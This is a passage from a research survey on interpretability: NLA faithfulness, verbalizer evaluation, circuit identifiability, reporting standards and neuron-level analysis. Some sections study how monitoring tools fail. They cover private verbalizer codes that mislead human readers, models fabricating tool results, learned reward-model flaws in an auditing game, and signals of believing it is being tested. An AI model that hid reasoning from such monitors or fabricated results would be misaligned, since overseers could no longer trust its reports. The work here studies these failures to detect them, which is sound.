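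Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would produce the same pattern. Devbunova's probe had this problem with layout. Formatting explains the steering result less well, because the team derived the steering direction by comparing a prompt that announced a test with a matched prompt that did not. Even so, that direction might represent the topic of testing rather than a belief about the current situation.

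The proposed check extends the rabbit experiment. Researchers edit the claim about purpose and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it stays the same, the score does not support the claim. If it changes, they steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether its behavior changes as the claim predicts. This makes the claim testable, though several interpretations may still predict the same change.

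### Identifying an activation and describing it truly

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured the gap between identifying an activation and describing it. The test used a publicly released natural language autoencoder (NLA) for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and activations from 40 real chatbot conversations. It compared the NLA's own description of an activation with up to eight rival descriptions. The reconstructor turned every description into an estimate of the activation, and the description with the closer estimate won the comparison.

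The original description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of other conversations. In a harder version of the test, another language model rewrote the original to read equally well but contain a false claim, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright". The original won only 60.2% of these comparisons (95% confidence interval 47 to 73%), where guessing would give 50%. Its win rate ranged from 56 to 64% when the rewrite contained one, two or four false claims.

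One false claim increased the angle between the reconstructor's estimate and the real activation by 0.06 degrees on average, while substituting another conversation's description increased it by 23.86 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, so rewording worsened the estimate much more than a false claim did.

The lineup favored the NLA in that the reconstructor had trained with the verbalizer and the comparison used the real activation, which a human reader never sees. But it also put the NLA at a disadvantage, because Denamganaï assumed that the original descriptions were true, and NLAs make many false claims. When the edit replaced one false claim with another, neither version was true, which would have pulled the result toward 50%. The experiment also covers only one NLA and only claims about the conversation, and Denamganaï did not test whether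 someone could pick out the true description just by reading the conversation.

A larger audit of an NLA for the same model points the same way. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed 1,517 specific claims to false alternatives and measured how much the reconstruction suffered. The score was

r = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor),

where the floor is the average similarity between estimates and mismatched activations. The unedited descriptions scored 0.84. Changing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 in only 2.1% of cases, and by more than 0.02 in only 4.2%. Paraphrasing left the score largely intact, but hiding the content words ruined it, which suggests that the general topic does most of the work.

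Dingeto treats the roughly 2% figure as a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. A related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The activation may also lack most of the details. After correction for guessing, probes recovered about 6% of specific facts, compared with 18% for the general topic. A verbalizer that writes specific sentences about such an activation has to make up some of the details.

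Denamganaï cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner that started training from implausible summaries instead of the usual ones. The resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the standard version, although a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible. Reinforcement learning also reduced the share of the standard version's claims judged plausible, from 21% to 7.6%.

### Private codes

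Training the verbalizer and reconstructor together could also produce a code that misleads human readers. For example, the verbalizer might write "red" whenever the activation means "blue", and the reconstructor would still decode it correctly.

Dingeto found such codes in small artificial models trained on fill-in-the-blank stories, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard runs, the reconstruction depended on some false wording. He then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never been exposed to this verbalizer's output. The share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims still affected it. Swapping the reconstructor therefore distinguishes a private code from ordinary English.

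There is little sign of such codes in larger NLAs so far. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, and the reconstruction score dropped only slightly. Denamganaï had an outside model reword descriptions without changing their meaning. The typical rewording moved the estimate 2.1% as far as substituting a description from another conversation did, although 5% of rewordings moved it more than 25% as far. The more immediate problem with these NLAs is that their descriptions contain false statements in ordinary English.

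### Rewarding true claims

One response is to train for accuracy directly. Dingeto tried this by rewarding the verbalizer for claims that affected the reconstruction. The verbalizer raised its score by merging and rearranging sentences, but he found no improvement in a separate audit.

He then trained the model being explained instead, with a method called RECAP. It adds small linear classifiers during the model's training so that chosen content stays readable in its activations. In the artificial models, new NLAs then described this content correctly almost every time and developed no codes. In Pythia-160M, they described it correctly 44 to 46% of the time, compared with almost never without RECAP. A separate probe could also distinguish true descriptions from false ones, even after an adversary edited the false ones to get the best possible reconstruction score. Its AUROC was 0.95, compared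 with 0.51 without RECAP. But developers have to choose the content in advance and retrain the model, which gives up much of the appeal of a tool that can report things nobody asked about.

Bazzani and Mossing kept the model fixed and tested NLAs for Qwen3-8B on tasks that resemble audits. Besides asking what the model knew about a text's author, they tested two kinds of misbehavior:

- **Misleading hints:** The model answered a multiple-choice question after 30 examples in which a black square marked the correct option. This time the square marked a wrong one. When the model chose the wrong option, a judge had to infer from the NLA's description whether the square had caused the error. The researchers knew the answer because they had also asked the question without the misleading mark.
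- **Fabrication:** The model had to look up a fact or a status with a broken tool, and it invented the result. The test was whether the description revealed that the model had made it up.

Like the other scores, the hint scores rose early in training. They then stayed flat, while the math and book-dating scores fell. Changes to the NLA's design did not improve the hint scores. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. The fabrication results varied too much between training runs to compare different NLAs.

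The researchers then added a reward for true claims. Claude Opus 4.8 checked each description against the text so far and several possible continuations, crediting correct claims and penalizing false ones. Using this reward for only 50 extra steps at the end of training made claims about the text substantially more accurate. The only clear downside was that the NLA became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had artificially added to the activations.

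When the researchers applied a similar reward throughout training, the descriptions had fewer false claims but became vague. For a text about a Korean-language program at Cornell, an ordinary NLA wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola, while the NLA trained for accuracy throughout described an academic event "likely" in a university setting. The judge also ignored claims it could not check, including claims about the model's inner state. These are the claims an auditor most needs to trust, but the reward does not train the NLA to make them accurate.

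*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between two models to reduce invented details. The first reconstructs the original text from an activation without seeing any question. The second answers questions using only the reconstructed text, so a user can check whether an error was already in that text. Training uses pairs of the first model's own reconstructions and favors the one that better preserves the general meaning, details, names and numbers.

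On six kinds of text, each at most 64 tokens long, this method beat the strongest earlier verbalizer by up to 17.1 percentage points on questions about the gist and 9.3 on questions about details. Before preference training, it did worse than several earlier methods. It also invented patients' names far less often in summaries of medical records.

The main scores probably overstate how well the method works, because the same language model graded the answers and supplied the rewards during training. The reconstructions also became more repetitive. When Llama-3.1-8B decoded its own activations, the share of outputs in which at least half the four-token sequences were repeats rose from 0.6% to 28.4%. In addition, the method recovers the model's input text, which an auditor usually already has.

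### Reading the activation or guessing from the text

An activation often contains enough information to reconstruct much of the input. A verbalizer could therefore answer questions by recovering the text and reasoning about it, without revealing anything else about the model. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested how far earlier results could be explained without access to a model's activations. The tasks asked for facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. A verbalizer trained on LatentQA got 64% right on average when reading Llama 3.1 8B's activations. The ordinary Llama model, given only the text and the question, also got 64%. With Ministral 8B, the text-only model got 68% and the verbalizer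 61%. Success on these tasks is therefore no evidence that a verbalizer reveals more than the text does.

They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and had ordinary Llama answer the questions from this imperfect copy. Llama did at least as well as the verbalizer in four of six categories. This control shows that the activations contain enough of the text to answer many of the questions, but it doesn't show that the verbalizer answers them by reconstructing the text.

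To tell whether a verbalizer is reading the activations or guessing from the text, researchers need activations that contain something the text does not. They can leave the text unchanged and add a direction for a concept to the model's activations. Someone who reads only the text cannot know which concept was added, so a verbalizer that names it more often than chance must be using the activation. Bazzani and Mossing did this with 57 concepts while Qwen3-8B read ordinary web pages. Their NLAs became better at naming the concepts over most of training, and did better when they read a layer at or soon after the one where the researchers had added the concept. The models that play Taboo provide a more natural test, because they learned the secret word in training and it does not appear in the prompt. An added direction may be stronger or cleaner than anything the model computes by itself, so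 success at naming added concepts does not guarantee success with subtle thoughts.

A verbalizer can pass the text-only comparison and still give answers based on its own knowledge rather than the knowledge of the model it describes. Li and colleagues tested this by giving the two models different knowledge. When the verbalizer had facts that the other model lacked, its answers tended to reflect those facts. If both models have the same knowledge, a correct answer doesn't show which model the knowledge came from.

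In one of the NLA's best results, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an AI agent an NLA to investigate a version of the model from Anthropic's auditing game. The agent could discover that the model had learned about flaws in reward models, even without access to the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. However, the verbalizer began as a copy of the model under investigation, which had been trained on documents about the flaws. A phrase such as "known reward model biases" might therefore come from the activation or from what the verbalizer had already learned from those documents. Either would help an auditor, but only a phrase that came from the activation would show what the model was representing when it answered.

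Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, reduce this risk by writing descriptions and testing their fit in separate steps. Their method, Concept Lens, uses the prompt and clues from the activation to propose short phrases, such as "black hole". It then computes a separate representation of each phrase and measures how well that representation matches the activation, regardless of how likely the model was to write the phrase. They tested the method on 2,400 puzzles that hint at a concept without naming it. When the researchers made sure the correct phrase was among the candidates, it ranked in the top ten for 80 to 99% of puzzles, depending on the model. When Concept Lens had to propose the candidates itself, this fell to 23 to 62%, mainly because it often failed to propose the correct phrase.

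## When several explanations fit: uniqueness and reporting standards

Contradictory explanations can pass the same test, so anyone who claims to have found *the* circuit for a behavior, or *the* meaning of a feature, needs to show that their explanation passes and that contradictory ones fail. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if only one value of it fits the available evidence, and several groups have applied this idea to interpretability.

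### Two circuits in one tiny network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* contains an example small enough to check by hand. A network has an input X, which is 0 or 1, and two internal components, A and B, which both copy X. Its output is

Y = A OR B,

which is 1 if at least one component is 1. Y therefore always equals X.

This behavior has four candidate circuits: the empty circuit, A alone, B alone, and A and B together. The usual faithfulness test keeps the circuit intact, sets everything outside it to 0, and compares the output with the full network's. When the circuit is A alone, the test sets B to 0, so the output is A, which equals X, and the circuit gets a perfect score. B alone and both together also get perfect scores. Only the empty circuit fails, because it outputs 0 even when X is 1.

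Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A alone and B alone. No general preference can break this tie, because swapping the two components leaves the network unchanged.

Suppose the researchers also force one component to a fixed value and ask what the network will do. Each circuit makes a prediction, but it ignores any change to a component outside it. If they force A to 1, for example, the network outputs 1 whatever X is, while the circuit with B alone predicts that Y will still equal X. The table shows how often each circuit is wrong if X is 0 half of the time:

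| Circuit | Ordinary runs | A forced to 0 | A forced to 1 | B forced to 0 | B forced to 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| A alone | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B alone | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the circuit with both components is always right. Someone who thought that A alone produced the behavior would expect removing A to stop it, but B would still produce it. Wang and colleagues' completeness test would also reveal this. In a large model, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

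### Counting explanations in toy networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that the researchers could list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers searched for explanations in two directions.

Starting from the network, they looked for circuits that compute XOR perfectly by themselves. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that match the neurons' activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in total.

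Starting from the algorithm, they took two ways of building XOR out of simpler gates and searched for neurons that could correspond to each gate. To test a match, they replaced the neurons' activations with those from another input, made the same swap in the algorithm and compared the outputs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so by this test the same network implements both.

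The totals are hard to interpret. They count explanations as separate even if they differ by only one neuron, so many may be minor variants. But the search also left out interpretations in which several neurons together represent one gate. Two algorithms match perfectly regardless of how variants are counted.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

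Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though only up to about four gates. Large models have to use their capacity for many tasks, so they might be less ambiguous than these toy networks. But a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may differ, but think anyone who expects the ambiguity to vanish at scale should show why.

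SAEs trained on real models show some evidence of similar ambiguity. Lin and Liu cite work by Patrick Leask and colleagues, who trained SAEs of different sizes on the same model. About a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one, and some of the larger SAE's features could be expressed as combinations of the smaller one's. It is therefore doubtful that either dictionary lists the model's basic concepts.

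### The general form

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes any attempt to explain a model by three choices: a distribution μ over questions about the model, a class 𝓔 of allowed explanations, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. Let q(M) be the true answer to question q about model M, and S_e(q) the answer that explanation e gives. The risk of e is its average error,

L_μ(e) = average of D(q(M), S_e(q)) over questions q drawn from μ.

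The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in 𝓔 has the lowest risk, apart from differences that the researchers decided beforehand to ignore. In the OR network, three circuits have zero risk if μ contains only ordinary runs, but only one does if μ also includes the forced values.

Many familiar scores have this form. For a linear probe, each question is which label belongs to an activation, 𝓔 is the set of all linear classifiers, and D is the number of mistakes. For a circuit, each question is what the model outputs, and 𝓔 is the set of possible subsets of the model.

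Identifiability therefore depends on the questions and the allowed explanations as well as on the network. Adding questions can only reduce the number of explanations that answer every question correctly, and widening 𝓔 can only increase it. When several remain, the paper recommends reporting all of them. For the OR network tested only on ordinary runs, that would mean reporting that either component is enough.

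### Four ways for an explanation to fail

The same paper separates four failures that researchers often lump together as fragility.

Estimation error comes from chance and limited data. A new random seed or sample of prompts can change the result, or one of many tests can come out positive by luck, as in the salmon study. Larger samples and corrections for multiple tests help.

A poor fit means even the best explanation in the allowed class has a high expected error. A small circuit may reproduce little of a behavior because the behavior involves much more of the model, and a linear probe may miss a property that the model stores nonlinearly. Researchers then need a wider class of explanations.

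The problem in the OR network is that the explanation is not unique. More data of the same kind would not help, because all three circuits would still score perfectly.

Researchers may also measure something other than what they claim, as when a paper presents a probe's accuracy at predicting a property as evidence that the model uses that property. Such a measurement may not support the claim, even if it is precise.

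One of the two common causes of non-uniqueness is that the data do not vary enough. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model in whose training texts all doctors are men and no other men appear. One of the model's neurons makes it choose masculine words in Spanish. If the neuron stands for "doctor", the model infers gender from profession, which is a bias. If it stands for "male", the model may only be expressing a gender that the text states. Both interpretations fit the training texts, but testing the model on a sentence about a male nurse could distinguish them.

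The other cause is redundancy in the model. No input to the OR network makes A and B differ, so researchers have to intervene on the network rather than try new inputs. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, but only one is magnetized, and you need a magnet to tell them apart.

### Mappings flexible enough to fit anything

Widening the class of allowed explanations can make a test almost impossible to fail. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed this for searches that match the variables of an algorithm with parts of a network's activations. Such a search learns a reversible function φ, which turns an activation h into a new list of numbers. One block of this list is supposed to hold a variable of the algorithm. Researchers replace the block with the one from another input and convert the list back:

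h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) with the block replaced).

Researchers make the same swap in the algorithm as in the model and check whether the two outputs agree. The share of agreements is the interchange-intervention accuracy. Distributed alignment search, the method in the dispute over patching illusions, allows only linear functions that preserve lengths and angles, such as rotations.

Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a limit on φ, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly with any network, under five assumptions:

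- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly speaking, since the activation still contains the whole input, φ itself can then compute what the algorithm would answer after the swap and supply an activation that makes the network give that answer.

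The experiments did not rely on the last assumption. The team tested Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters on completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. Their algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. When φ was a neural network, the algorithm perfectly matched randomly initialized models of every size, although these models could not do the task. With an eight-layer φ, the match was almost perfect throughout the largest model's training, even though the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. With a linear φ, the match was close to perfect only when this model was fully trained.

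The test was therefore informative because φ was restricted to linear functions. This restriction can also affect where researchers conclude a variable is located. In a small network that compared pairs of inputs, the relevant variables appeared to become much harder to find in the third layer when φ was linear. When φ was flexible, the difference between layers disappeared.

The proof shows that a suitable φ exists, but not that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs, so matching any algorithm to any network is harder in practice than in theory. One candidate algorithm, which copies the first input into a variable, stayed at about 50% accuracy, which is chance on a task with two possible answers, even with a flexible φ. Sutter and colleagues suspect their φ was too small.

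Allowing only linear functions does not fully solve the problem, because models may store some information nonlinearly. Researchers never settled the similar question of how powerful a probe should be. Fitting the same kind of φ to a copy of the network with random weights is again a useful control.

### Proposed reporting standards

When evidence fits several explanations, readers need to know which alternatives the researchers ruled out and which they only assumed were wrong. Several recent proposals would require authors to report this, but their requirements differ.

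Lin and Liu borrow a convention from economics, where authors who claim a causal effect state the assumptions that let them infer it from their data. Their central point is that validation is not identification: a good score shows what happened in an experiment, but not why the result supports one mechanism over others. Their proposal has five parts:

1. The abstract states whether the paper makes a causal claim.
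2. If it does, the abstract names the strategy that supports the claim.
3. A numbered section lists the assumptions, with reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, the authors test it, show how the results change if it is false, or name a finding that would count against it.
5. The authors discuss what would remain of their conclusions if key assumptions failed.

For Wang and colleagues' circuit in GPT-2, the list would include the assumptions that the circuit contains every pathway for the behavior, that patching does not activate other pathways, and that the logit difference captures what matters about the behavior.

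Joshi and colleagues focus on how claims are worded. They distinguish three levels of evidence: associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened on a particular input if something inside the model had been different. A claim should not be at a higher level than its evidence. A researcher with an accurate probe can write that refusal "is decodable from" a layer, but not that the layer "encodes" refusal, because "encodes" suggests a role in the computation. Authors can sometimes fix such a mismatch by changing a verb, or by writing "a circuit" instead of "the circuit".

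Lee and colleagues set three conditions for the claim itself. It must be falsifiable, so that some test could prove it wrong; reproducible, so that repeated runs and slightly altered inputs point to the same mechanism; and predictive, so that it says in advance what the model will do in new conditions. The translation example shows why they want all three. Both interpretations of the neuron can be reproduced on familiar texts, and only their predictions for unfamiliar texts differ.

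To change how the field reviews its work, Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed attempts and criticism of published papers at any time. The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines and keep revising them, much as Wikipedia editors revise articles. Software would trace each claim to the evidence and assumptions behind it and warn users following that claim if any of these turned out to be false. Lan and colleagues have not yet built the platform or recruited users.

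*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* has the broadest list of reporting standards. It asks authors to name the behavior, the questions and the allowed explanations, and to report the remaining error, the uncertainty, the results of controls and any other explanations that fit. They don't have to use the formal notation, but they should be able to state their choices.

| Proposal | Main requirement | Problem it mainly addresses |
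|---|---|---|
| *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* | State the task, the uncertainty and the rival explanations | All four failures |
| Lin and Liu | List and test the assumptions behind causal claims | Non-uniqueness |
| Joshi and colleagues | Match the wording to the evidence | Measuring something other than what is claimed |
| Lee and colleagues | Make claims falsifiable, reproducible and predictive | Unstable results and claims that fail on new inputs |
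| Lan and colleagues | Keep reviewing papers after publication | Errors and conflicts that emerge later |

If an author disclosed the assumption that A is the only pathway in the OR network, readers would know what to doubt, but someone would still have to force B to 1 and check the output to find the right circuit.

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, accept agreement between several methods as a good sign but point out that all the methods may be wrong in the same way. They therefore require each method to give consistent explanations in related cases before its agreement with the others counts. Even this would not be enough for the OR network if every method used only ordinary runs.

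Researchers often do not compare competing explanations. *Position: Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (2026) criticizes research on DNA models because most of it applies one method and reports a few successes. In a benchmark on where certain proteins bind to DNA, different methods often gave contradictory explanations of the same prediction and missed DNA patterns that biologists already knew were relevant. The paper recommends evaluations modeled on clinical trials, which must report harmful results as well as good ones.

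### How far papers comply

Lin and Liu checked ten well-known interpretability papers, and none had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed such assumptions in part, and four stated none. Five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without explaining why the score supported it, and three more did so with some caveats. The other two kept validation and identification separate, and both were critiques of existing methods. One person classified all the papers, which were not a random sample.

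A larger check, with two coders and 30 papers, also found no dedicated section on assumptions in any of them. But the coders saw only the title, the abstract and basic details such as the venue, and such a section would be in the main text. The larger check is therefore weak evidence that the papers lacked these sections, and the smaller check is better evidence.

The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions. Their agreement was 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but the coding rules may have been unclear too. The number of papers counted as using a validation score in place of an argument for identification was 19 or 26 out of 30, depending on how disagreements were settled.

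Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence for them. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% were worded in a way that allowed a stronger reading than the method supported (95% confidence interval about 44 to 63%). The wording was one level above the evidence for 41.1% of claims and two levels above it for 12.4%. Such gaps were no more common in abstracts than elsewhere, so lack of space does not explain them. The rate averaged 64% in papers on circuit discovery and 35% in applied papers, which more often describe how well a system works than what happens inside it.

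The language model Claude Opus 4.5 did the original coding. When seven models repeated it, their agreement was moderate (0.56 for claim strength and 0.66 for method strength, where 1 is perfect). People checked 43 of the claims against the papers and corrected 16% of them, mostly for minor errors such as where in the paper the claim appeared.

The rules were also strict. "Encodes" counted as a claim on the highest level, although many researchers use it loosely, and "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". When the team stopped counting gaps that rested only on conventional phrases, the rate fell to 47.0%. They warn against citing the figure as evidence that findings in the field are untrustworthy, because it measures how a reader could misunderstand a paper, not whether its results are correct.

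Lee and colleagues rated four families of methods against their three conditions, and none met all of them:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models first predict a set of concepts chosen by experts, such as signs of arthritis in an X-ray, and base their answer on those concepts. The ratings are the team's own judgments, and the paper gives no procedure for assigning them. They also cover whole families of methods, although a single probing study can make a much more testable claim than the average probing study.

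### Freedom, usefulness and simplicity

Rules of this kind could burden exploratory work, in which researchers are still looking for a hypothesis, and the proposals make some allowance for this. The framework in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is not meant for such work, and Lin and Liu exempt papers that make no causal claims. Lan and colleagues want guidelines to be minimal, open to revision, and not treated as a checklist that proves a study is sound. Lin and Liu acknowledge that sections on assumptions could become boilerplate, and ask reviewers to look for real tests. These exemptions seem reasonable if authors label exploratory results clearly, but the mismatch between wording and evidence suggests they often do not.

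A more fundamental objection is that a useful explanation may not need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously. Wu and colleagues defended distributed alignment search partly by arguing that its results help to predict and control a model, whatever else may be true of them. Similarly, classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results, so physicists can use whichever is more convenient.

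The comparison works only for explanations that agree on everything a user might do. The circuits with A alone and B alone agree on ordinary runs but make different predictions once someone changes a component. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that success on a practical test supports a prediction about new conditions only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test and fail later. They cite SAE probes that did worse on unfamiliar data. A detector used only under the conditions in which it was tested may not need a unique explanation, but disabling a behavior requires knowing every pathway that can produce it.

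Simplicity is the traditional way to choose between theories that fit the same facts, and it does reduce the number of candidates. But Méloux and colleagues found that it still left more than one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. In the OR network, preferring the smallest circuit rejects the only circuit that correctly predicts every intervention. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts a preference for simplicity if researchers report it as an assumption. Simplicity is still a sensible guide to which explanation to test first.

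## How one method replaces another

Around 2023, many interpretability researchers stopped studying single neurons and turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). By late 2026, some were studying neurons again. Without known correct answers to check the methods against, it is hard to tell whether such a change is an improvement or only fashion.

### How thermometers improved without a standard

Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes a similar problem that scientists faced in measuring temperature. A thermometer reads correctly between its fixed points only if its fluid expands evenly as it warms, but to check this you already need to know the true temperature. Among thermometers set to 0 at water's freezing point and 100 at its boiling point, one filled with alcohol read about 44 when one filled with mercury read 50, and one filled with water read about 26.

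People first judged temperature by their sense of warm and cold. They trusted early instruments without a numbered scale because the readings mostly agreed with that sense, and then used the instruments to correct it. Lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one, but the instrument gives the same reading. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. People use an imperfect standard to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the first.

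In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers without assuming how any fluid expands. He required instruments of the same type to agree, since a type that gives two readings for one temperature cannot be right both times. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures, where the reading depended on the kind of glass. Air thermometers agreed well even when he varied the density of the air. Their agreement did not prove them correct, because they could all share an error. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature by heat and work instead of by any particular substance. He and James Joule used existing thermometers to estimate how far the air thermometer deviated from the new definition. The deviation was slight, so the earlier readings needed little correction.

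Researchers could improve interpretability methods in the same way, by starting from results they have some reason to trust and then explaining where those results were wrong. Temperature was easier in one respect, because it turned out to be a single quantity, whereas a model may not have one correct list of parts.

### Why researchers gave up on neurons

In this debate, a neuron is one of the numbers that an MLP computes before compressing them into its output. Researchers gave up on neurons mainly because many respond to things that seem unrelated, a property called polysemanticity. The most famous example is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. If so, the mixtures would be largely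 arbitrary, and researchers would have to untangle them before they could study anything, which is what SAEs were meant to do.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) give two further reasons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. Models seemed to represent the same concept differently from layer to layer, which would make neurons in different layers hard to relate. Facts also seemed to be spread over many neurons.

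The early scores were bad too. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata recalls two results from 2023. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the Anthropic paper that did much to popularize SAEs, the median neuron of a small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started labeled GPT-2 XL's neurons and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

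### Part of the way back

Transluce, a research lab that builds tools for understanding AI systems, kept working on neurons. In 2024, Dami Choi and colleagues there published automatic descriptions of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) then showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons had been unfair to neurons because they used the MLP's compressed output instead of the neurons themselves. Unlike the numbers in that output, each neuron passes separately through a nonlinear function, which makes the network more likely to align meaningful quantities with single neurons.

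The test was whether a small circuit could make Llama 3.1 8B choose the verb form that fits the subject, such as "are" after "The parents". The team estimated each unit's importance from 300 pairs of sentences, kept the most important units and tested the resulting circuit on 40 other pairs. Let m(X) be the average difference between the logits of the right and wrong verb forms when everything outside X is held at its average value. For a circuit C in a model M,

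faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness = [m(M\C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)],

where m(∅) is the result with every unit held at its average. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it does the task alone, and a completeness of 0, because the rest of the model cannot do it. (This covers one case of Wang and colleagues' completeness test, in which the whole circuit is removed.)

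Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than those made of SAE features. The remaining gap closed when Arora and colleagues changed how they estimated each component's importance. The usual method averages gradients over several steps between two inputs. Their method treats the model's nonlinear parts as fixed for the given input and needs only one gradient calculation. With it, about 200 neurons achieved nearly perfect scores. The change helped the SAEs little or not at all, which suggests that much of their apparent advantage had come from comparing them with a weak version of the alternative.

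The team also repeated one of Anthropic's attribution-graph studies, in which a model names the capital of the state containing a given city. They found small sets of neurons for the intermediate steps, such as getting from the city to its state, and could change the answer by steering them. Using neurons requires no extra training and leaves no reconstruction error to explain. However, a small circuit can consist of neurons that nobody understands, and choosing a verb form is a simple task.

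Cammarata makes a much larger claim, as a working hypothesis, that the field misread the evidence that convinced it of superposition. He attributes the hard-to-interpret neurons in InceptionV1's last layer to the model's architecture. In a version with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, he judges 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had neurons for broader categories, such as many kinds of car, instead of more arbitrary mixtures. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

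He also withdraws a finding he made with Chris Olah in 2019. They found a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and thought the network was storing the car signal there for later layers to recover. He now reports that nothing in the network uses that combination. In his view, most of the remaining mixtures come from neurons that expand to detect neighboring patterns during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

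From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. The audits seem to count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. The models, the tools and the standard all changed between the 1.7% and 90% figures, so the rise does not measure progress. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how researchers treat weak activations and what they count as one thing. A strict rater might have called the "do it yourself" neuron polysemantic.

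A companion study puts more of this to the test. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested them in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
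- The team replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones that a model predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the damage that could be undone.
- A model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% figure is the weakest evidence, because Heap and colleagues found that descriptions of SAE entries from random networks can also score well on detection. The 73% figure is more informative because it measures whether the description preserves the neuron's effect on the model. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

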